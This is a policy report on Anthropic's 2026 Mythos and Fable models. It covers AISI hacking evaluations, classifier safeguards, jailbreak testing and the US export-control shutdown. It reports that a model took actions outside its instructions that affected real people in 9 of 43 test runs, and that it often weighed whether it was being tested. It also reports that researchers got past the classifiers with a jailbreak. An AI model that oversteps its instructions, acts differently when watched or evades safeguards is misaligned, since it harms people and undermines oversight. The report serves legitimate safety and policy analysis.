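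The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment.

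These numbers could overstate the model's ability in real attacks, because the simulated network had no human defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and declined to say how it would do against strong defences. The numbers could also be too low, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens and the model's performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further.

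The results were also soon out of date. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anyone basing a restriction on the April results would have assumed that the model could not complete the industrial simulation. Officials who rely on an assessment need to know which version it covers, and developers need to repeat the tests when the model changes.

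Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, they argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The benchmark results are a fair warning against treating Mythos Preview as unique, although AISI's newer tests put the updated version ahead of GPT-5.5. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence, because a rare disaster is unlikely to happen within a few weeks anyway, and OpenAI also offered its less restricted cyber models only to vetted users.

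### A decision outside the company's own policy

Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework in which the company says how it will manage catastrophic risks. The assessment under the policy covered known and new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) and automated research. A separate chapter covered hacking and set no threshold for it. Like some earlier models, Mythos Preview met the policy's threshold for misalignment, which concerns models with enough access and independence to make a later catastrophe more likely if they misbehaved. It may also have crossed the lower biological threshold. But Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk low in every area the policy assessment covered, and the policy did not require the company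 to hold the model back.

Anthropic withheld the model because of a danger for which its policy had set no limit. This shows a commendable willingness to act on what it found. But nobody who read the policy in March could have predicted the decision, and Anthropic could have released the model without breaking the policy. A law like SB 53, which holds a developer to its published framework, can do little to constrain choices that the framework leaves open.

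Anthropic relied on vetting its Glasswing partners, so its automated monitors recorded their hacking requests without blocking any. The monitors sorted these requests into three groups: those with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm; those with some legitimate uses but serious potential for harm, such as developing an exploit; and those that are usually harmless, such as looking for flaws. Anthropic said that in a model for the public it would block the first group and most of the second.

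### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for existing users of Mythos Preview. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards.

If a user asks Fable 5 to turn a flaw in a hospital's record system into a working attack, a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests, flags the message. The request then goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice of the switch. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete such high-risk requests. A Glasswing partner that sends the same request to Mythos 5 gets the stronger model's answer, because Anthropic has lifted the hacking safeguards for that version.

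The classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. The distillation classifiers support the others, since a distilled copy of the model could lack safeguards. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered a switch to the older model. But at launch the classifiers caught most requests in biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, so a biologist would have triggered them constantly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says a later update substantially reduced such errors.

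Tests of a model's abilities don't show whether its filters work, so the design needs its own tests. Anthropic first ran hacking tasks through Fable 5 without trying to evade the classifiers, and the model made no progress on the tasks. Anthropic then looked for jailbreaks. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks many kinds of forbidden request. Another partner tried 30 published techniques on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak, despite having only a short time with the system.

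That last result deserves more weight than the 1,000 hours because it came from skilled testers with little time. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the attacker first. For this reason, it also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, even for business customers who had previously arranged for it to store nothing.

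The launch came one week after Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. The launch can be reconciled with that statement because the company said on 2 June that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and it admitted accepting overly broad filters for Fable 5 to release the model sooner. But Anthropic did not need any outsider to agree that the filters were now strong enough, and it stood to make a lot of money by deciding that they were.

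A US export-control order took both versions offline later in June, until the government lifted it. Anthropic continued to release two versions afterwards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, each describe two configurations of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

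### Vetting the users

In August Anthropic found a way to share the model's results without giving customers direct access to it. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a fixed type of output, such as a list of suggested repairs. Customers cannot write to the model, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. This lowers the risk considerably, though a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker who scans stolen code.

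Since 6 October security teams have also been able to apply for direct access at three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| Level | Work it permits | Who may apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
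| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual must show government ID and may have to take a live photograph. A company that wants Red Team Access must supply evidence of its security work and confirm that it uses background checks and controlled devices. Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data at every access level. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

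The programme also restricts derivatives by contract. Approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, and its staff must review the results before the client sees them. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers give the model instructions. A firm that sells one anyway can lose its access, but the contract binds only people who signed it.

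In six months the programme went from serving about 50 organisations to admitting individual researchers after a two-day check. This helped many more defenders, but it also made it easier to gain the lowest level of access by deception. Because an identity check can't establish what someone intends, the programme has to rely on the remaining filters, the stored records and the threat of losing the account to prevent misuse.

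OpenAI had a similar arrangement before Fable 5 appeared. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organisations for access to models that could speed up their defensive work. A table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Cyber, at 61 percent on a hacking benchmark and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3 percent. The two companies ran different tasks, so these scores don't establish which model is more capable.

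In the same table, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to everyone, scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which is restricted to vetted users, scored 61.7 percent. A restriction that named only Mythos would not have covered Opus 5.5. Anthropic avoided this problem by putting safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models too, and by including them in the verification programme.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

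Behavioural tests rely on a model acting in a test as it would in real use. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview during its main set of behavioural tests and found signs in about 29 percent of the transcripts that the model was considering whether it was in a test. Often the model did not mention this in its visible reasoning. Given its other evidence, the company thought the rate low enough to trust its overall assessment. It had not used this method on earlier models, so it could not say whether the rate was rising. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

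Test awareness affects some findings much more than others. A model cannot fake a successful break-in, so Mythos Preview demonstrated the ability when it took over AISI's simulated network, whether or not it suspected a test. A failure is weaker evidence of what a model can't do, because the model may have held back or the testers may have used it badly. The case for restricting Mythos Preview rested on successes, so it is solid. A case for releasing a model usually rests on failures or good behaviour, which test awareness can distort.

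Tests can also miss a danger because they are too short or too simple. Before letting staff use an early version of Mythos Preview in February, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, the first of its kind at the company. It later acknowledged that it had not understood how much risk the early versions posed, partly because its automated tests poorly imitated long sessions on networked computers. A test can itself cause harm. In 9 of 43 AISI test runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside its instructions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

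### What an outside reviewer could add

In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the August risk report, which covers Mythos 5. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assesses Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The researchers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

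If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, this agreement will stop being reassuring as they improve, and Anthropic has released two new versions of Mythos since July. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed none. METR had better terms for a second review in November, with extensive private data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. Neither review came before a release or gave METR any power to delay one.

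### The defenders left outside

Restricting a dual-use model also withholds it from people who would have used it well. In June, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access.

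Glasswing indirectly helped many outsiders, because a repair to Linux or a browser protects everyone who installs it. That was a good reason to begin with the organisations that maintain shared software. Such repairs do less for a small hospital whose own network is weak because of old software and reused passwords. AISI found that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems like this, and few of their owners would have qualified as partners.

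Early access also had commercial value, because the launch partners included large security companies and their smaller competitors could not offer customers the same searches. Anthropic reduced this disadvantage by selling a scanning product based on its public model Opus 4.8, which had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop.

Whether the restriction's benefits justified its drawbacks depends on how long the head start lasted and how well defenders used it. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. If that is right, giving the model to thousands more organisations in April would have produced many more reports than anyone could handle, while giving attackers the same tool. A restriction of a few months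 was defensible on those grounds, but a permanent one would have been much harder to justify, because outsiders would still have lacked the tool after attackers had obtained an equivalent elsewhere.

### A policy the company can rewrite

Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, two months before it withheld Mythos Preview. Earlier versions required a set of protections for each level of dangerous ability and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. The new version kept the thresholds for dangerous abilities but dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and it placed more emphasis on regular reports about the overall risk.

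The company argued that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe. If its competitors carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful of them would set the pace, and the developer that had stopped would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In April, Anthropic called it alarming that the world was heading for superhuman systems without stronger mechanisms to ensure safety across the industry.

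The argument is partly right, because stopping alone is a large sacrifice and achieves little if a rival releases an equivalent model a month later. But the same reasoning would have counted against Project Glasswing, where Anthropic also expected competitors to catch up. Anthropic held the model back anyway and considered the delay useful. Acting alone can evidently be worthwhile when a delay of a few months gives others time to prepare. The better objection to the old pledge is that it required a pause even when pausing would achieve nothing, but Anthropic could have fixed that by narrowing the pledge.

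A developer can also change its thresholds. In April Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, many models, including Mythos Preview, already gave the "significant help" described in its higher biological threshold. It said this was not what it had meant and that it would probably revise the wording. By August it had updated that threshold and the one for automated research. Anthropic disclosed the changes, and there can be good reasons to correct a badly drafted rule. But when a company rewrites a limit as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting the rule or avoiding the consequences of reaching the limit.

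METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. By then, Fable 5 had been on public sale for about five weeks, apart from the June interruption.

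## The US export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026)

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone, including Americans, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI model off the market. Export controls deal mainly with things that one party transfers to another, such as chips or blueprints, and it is doubtful that they cover a customer who only uses a model over the internet.

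### From release to shutdown and back

Soon after the launch on 9 June, officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

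A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. The letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered a French engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's offices as well as a customer in Paris. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

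Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it turned off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available. By Monday, its technical staff were meeting Commerce officials in Washington.

The first concession came two weeks after the order. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that a second letter from Lutnick, dated 26 June, allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". All of them were American. The department lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Officials first cleared the version with fewer safeguards, but only a short list of vetted defenders could use Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

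### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government did not publish its reasons. Its account comes from the leaked letter, unnamed officials and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) summarises Sacks's version in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*: a trusted partner of both the company and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

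Other officials described the same order of events. One said in Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. According to IAPP, another told Politico that officials imposed the controls only after "begging them for hours" failed.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night of the order. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It also said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic later tested whether other models could produce the code for the one exploit in the Amazon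 report. Every model it tested could, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved the launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

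Anthropic has published stronger evidence than the government on whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new, though most of it is the company's own. The government released no test showing that it did. But Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only the flaws in the Amazon report. Weaker models can match Fable 5 on easy flaws, but the concern is what Fable 5 could do with hard ones. If the technique also worked on those, matching results on the easy flaws would not show that the jailbreak was harmless. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but its posts describe no trial on harder targets.

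The government's account of what happened before the letter is more convincing than Anthropic's. Several officials said they had first asked for a pause or a fix, and Anthropic doesn't address that claim in either of its two posts. Still, a company may have good reasons to refuse a request that comes with no written evidence.

Neither account explains why Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would explain the concern better than the jailbreak does, but the report has only one source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

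### What Anthropic changed

The main technical change was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says that it blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases and sends those requests to the older Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often. Anthropic didn't consider the gap it closed dangerous. The company's filters already blocked many probably innocent requests as a precaution, and in its view the Amazon researchers had only got requests of that kind through.

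Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the department's experts thought well of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate two weeks earlier.

The company made four broader commitments to the government:

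- earlier access to new models and their safeguards, when a model significantly advances abilities that matter to national security
- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Some of this work was already under way, since Anthropic had been testing models with government partners for nearly two years. Anthropic made the commitments in a blog post and did not say whether the department had required any of them as a condition of lifting the controls.

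The dispute also showed that there was no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic said the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. A shared scale could shorten future disputes, but it won't resolve a government's distrust of a company's testing, which will extend to the scores the company assigns.

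### How an export-control letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian items that also have military or intelligence uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology". "Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce or use a covered item.

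Most exports need no licence. An exporter usually needs one because the item is on the department's control list, or because the exporter knows that a forbidden user or use is involved. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Rozenshtein dates the repeal to Trump's return to office, which is four months too early. By June 2026, no entry on the list covered Fable 5.

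It instead used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific customers in China. A letter covering every foreign person in the world had no precedent.

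### The two provisions Lutnick cited

The first was section 744.22 of the regulations, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the agency require a licence for "specific exports" of any item under the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries or be used in military equipment supporting those services. The countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea.

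Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that the department relied on a rule about a few countries to restrict people from all the others. The department could answer that the rule also covers diversion. A Russian officer could open an account through a front company in Portugal, so a licence requirement for Russia alone would be easy to evade. This reasonably supports covering more countries than the rule names, but describing every transfer to every foreigner as "specific exports" is much harder to justify. Lutnick also did not explain how military intelligence would use the models.

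Under the same section, BIS was to review licence applications with a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement was close to a ban. A Canadian law firm applying through Anthropic for access to a drafting tool would have faced that presumption.

The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, seems at first to fit much better. It concerns emerging technologies essential to national security and expressly allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

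But under U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, the department may control only technology that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. The letter came three days after the models' release, so the department would have to point to an earlier identification broad enough to cover them. It may skip public comment on an interim control, but it still needs the identification. When setting the level of control, it must also consider which countries US rules already restrict and who is likely to use the technology. A uniform worldwide requirement gives little sign that it did.

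Section 4817 has another limit that the Harvard essay overlooks. The department cannot use this power on anything protected as "informational materials", such as books and films, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions. The essay contrasts that act with export law, which it says lacks this protection. Whether an AI model or its answers are informational materials is an open question, but the department would have to answer it.

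### What does a foreign customer receive?

Both provisions apply only to exports. Sending an item out of the country is an export. Under the regulations, so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a "deemed export" and counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, a chip company in Texas that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on its staff has exported them to India.

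Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some software. The weights are on a server in the United States, which receives the question and sends back an answer. The department could claim that Anthropic has exported the weights, the answer, or access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest of these to treat as a controlled item, but the programmer in Toronto never receives them. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights would mostly have affected Anthropic's own foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem. Such a control would have left the public service running.

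An answer does reach the customer. If it explained how to build attack software that the regulations control, it could legally be "technology", and Anthropic would have sent it to Canada. Rozenshtein considers this argument plausible. However, most answers contain no such instructions, and Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any type of answer. On this theory, the department could demand filters that block controlled information. It could justify cutting off everyone only if the filters did not work, so the legal question depends partly on the disputed jailbreak.

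A further difficulty comes from 2009, when BIS advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter if a customer uses it to create controlled data and then exports the data. A developer might claim the same protection, but not very convincingly, because its model writes the answer itself, while an ordinary cloud company supplies only the computing power.

The order depended on the third theory, that using the model is itself an export, which is the weakest of the three. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that a provider exports no software when customers run a program on its servers without downloading it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The online software industry grew up relying on that conclusion. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "theoretical or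 potential access" to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. Fable 5 customers use the model without seeing its weights or source code.

The department's best reply is distillation, in which a foreign laboratory could train its own model on the answers it gets from Anthropic's. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers do this. The department could argue that access reveals the technology if it lets a rival obtain much of what is valuable in the model.

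That reply is a serious policy argument, but it is hard to reconcile with how the regulations treat object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The Harvard essay asks why the possibility of slow, imperfect extraction should matter for AI models if it doesn't for ordinary programs. The reply also doesn't justify the order's full scope, because distillation takes a great many questions and the order barred foreigners from asking even one.

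The order may still be lawful despite this guidance. Each advisory opinion answered one company's question about particular facts, and none considered a system that can write an exploit. A court might also let BIS change its position on a new technology. But BIS would have been changing a position that a whole industry relied on, in a private letter that didn't mention the old one.

### The bill to cover remote access

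On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over the internet. Its sponsors aimed it mainly at Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips but can rent time on them in data centres elsewhere.

Mike Lawler, the bill's author, said in the debate that existing export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said that current law did not explicitly cover remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if using an item over the internet already counted as an export.

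Speeches in one chamber do not settle what a 2018 statute means, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm an existing power rather than create a new one. Still, the department would have had to argue in court that it already had the authority that 369 members had just voted to give it.

The Remote Access Security Act would have given the order a much stronger legal basis. Its definition covers any item under US export jurisdiction if the commerce secretary determines that its use could seriously endanger national security, which is broad enough to include a model on an American server. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to keep Congress informed about the rules it planned to make and the danger they addressed. It had not become law by 25 June, when the lobbying group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

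### The Legion suit

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, so a customer brought the legal challenge. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's development team includes Canadians working in Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

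Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the models are informational materials. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Claims that an agency exceeded its powers matter more than usual here because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies.

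The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. That gave Legion most of what it wanted and probably left a judge little to decide, although courts sometimes continue a case when the government could easily repeat what it did. No ruling or dismissal had been reported by early December 2026. The department therefore did not have to defend its legal theory, and could still use it to send another company the same kind of letter.

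### A fast order with no published standard

The letter was an effective way to stop a hosted model. Anthropic took both models offline within hours, on a Friday night, without a hearing or a court order. SB 1047 would have required the attorney general to persuade a judge, and the European Commission normally starts with informal talks. Officials would need to act this quickly if a model were helping an enemy attack hospitals.

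The department meant to keep the models from foreigners, but its order also cut off Americans because it left no time to build a nationality check. The department could have avoided this by giving a day's notice of a narrower order, such as one restricting new accounts or requests about software flaws.

An emergency also does not explain why the government kept its reasons secret afterwards. The public learned the letter's wording from journalists. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had tested the models, whether rival models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to relent. A regulator that withdraws a product should be able to answer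 such questions, in a classified briefing if necessary. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that this kind of secrecy conflicts with the rule of law, since developers could not have known that the government would use export controls in this way.

The missing standard is a bigger problem, because other developers cannot learn from the case how to avoid the same treatment. Hoefer distinguishes two tests the government might have applied. The first would restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something that other models do not. The second would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. Hoefer thinks there is a serious case for each, because the first avoids burdening American firms for no benefit, while the second lets officials act before an ability has spread too widely to be withdrawn.

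Neither test fits what the department did. On the published evidence, the order fails the first test, because a Chinese model that the department could not withdraw produced the same exploit. The second test would also have covered GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models, but the department restricted only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials may have had secret evidence that explains the difference. Without it, Anthropic has a fair complaint that the same standard would halt every new frontier release, because every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses.

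Restricting a single company also invited suspicion about motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. None of this shows that Lutnick acted out of hostility, and the Commerce Department's willingness to settle within three weeks suggests that he didn't. But a published standard would have protected the department from that suspicion as much as it would have protected Anthropic.

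The order was also hard to reconcile with the administration's own policy. Ten days earlier, the president had signed Executive Order 14409, which ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Critics in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said the letter still amounted to licensing. Lutnick did little to counter that view when he announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

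On the night of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, so the company did not adopt this position in response to the order.

### Defenders and foreign customers

The shutdown cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software. If the danger was that attackers would soon have similar tools, the shutdown shortened defenders' head start. Defenders could still use Opus 4.8 and other companies' models, so the two-week loss was probably modest for most of them.

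Defenders outside the United States had to wait longer for access. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, so a rule aimed at Russian and Chinese intelligence stopped an allied government from testing the safeguards that American officials were worried about. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had just offered it. The partial permission of 26 June helped neither the institute nor the EU.

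Foreign businesses learned that an American official could cut them off from a model on a Friday evening. An industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI, which the administration was trying to promote. A foreign company can reduce the risk of being cut off by keeping a second supplier, but other American developers are subject to the same law, so the safest choice against that risk may be a Chinese supplier.

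A future order of this kind might affect only foreigners. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to let it collect information on users' citizenship and nationality. A developer with this information could keep serving Americans while blocking everyone else, which would remove much of the domestic pressure that helped to end the June order quickly.

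## The US voluntary review of new models and the staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the public, at the White House's request. No statute required OpenAI to agree. Officials were still designing a voluntary review of advanced models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, and GPT-5.6 became its first test. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after government testing. Critics say the United States now licenses frontier models without a licensing law. The administration denies this.

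### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set a 60-day deadline for the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to build a benchmark and a framework.

The classified benchmarking process measures how well a model can hack and determines the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The test depends on ability alone, so an efficiently trained model can't avoid it by staying under a computation limit, as it could under SB 53. But the order covers only hacking, so a model that could guide someone through growing a pathogen would fall outside it if its hacking ability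 were below the threshold. The order also has no rule on derivatives.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

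The 30 days end when the partners get access. Some news reports wrongly said they end at the public launch. Suppose Dogwood, the developer in the earlier examples, plans to give a model to a group of banks and software makers on 1 May and to everyone else on 1 June. The government could have the model from 1 April, two months before the public. The order does not limit how long the partners-only stage may last.

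Section 3 ends with a disclaimer. Nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The industry had fought hard over these terms. Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, although Tech Policy Press notes that the May draft and the final order both ruled out licensing. PBS reported that Trump declined to sign the earlier version on 21 May, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The signed order cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

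The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the text doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" or set a deadline for the government to answer a developer's question. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn why its model qualified and would then have little basis for disputing the decision.

### GPT-5.6 as the first case

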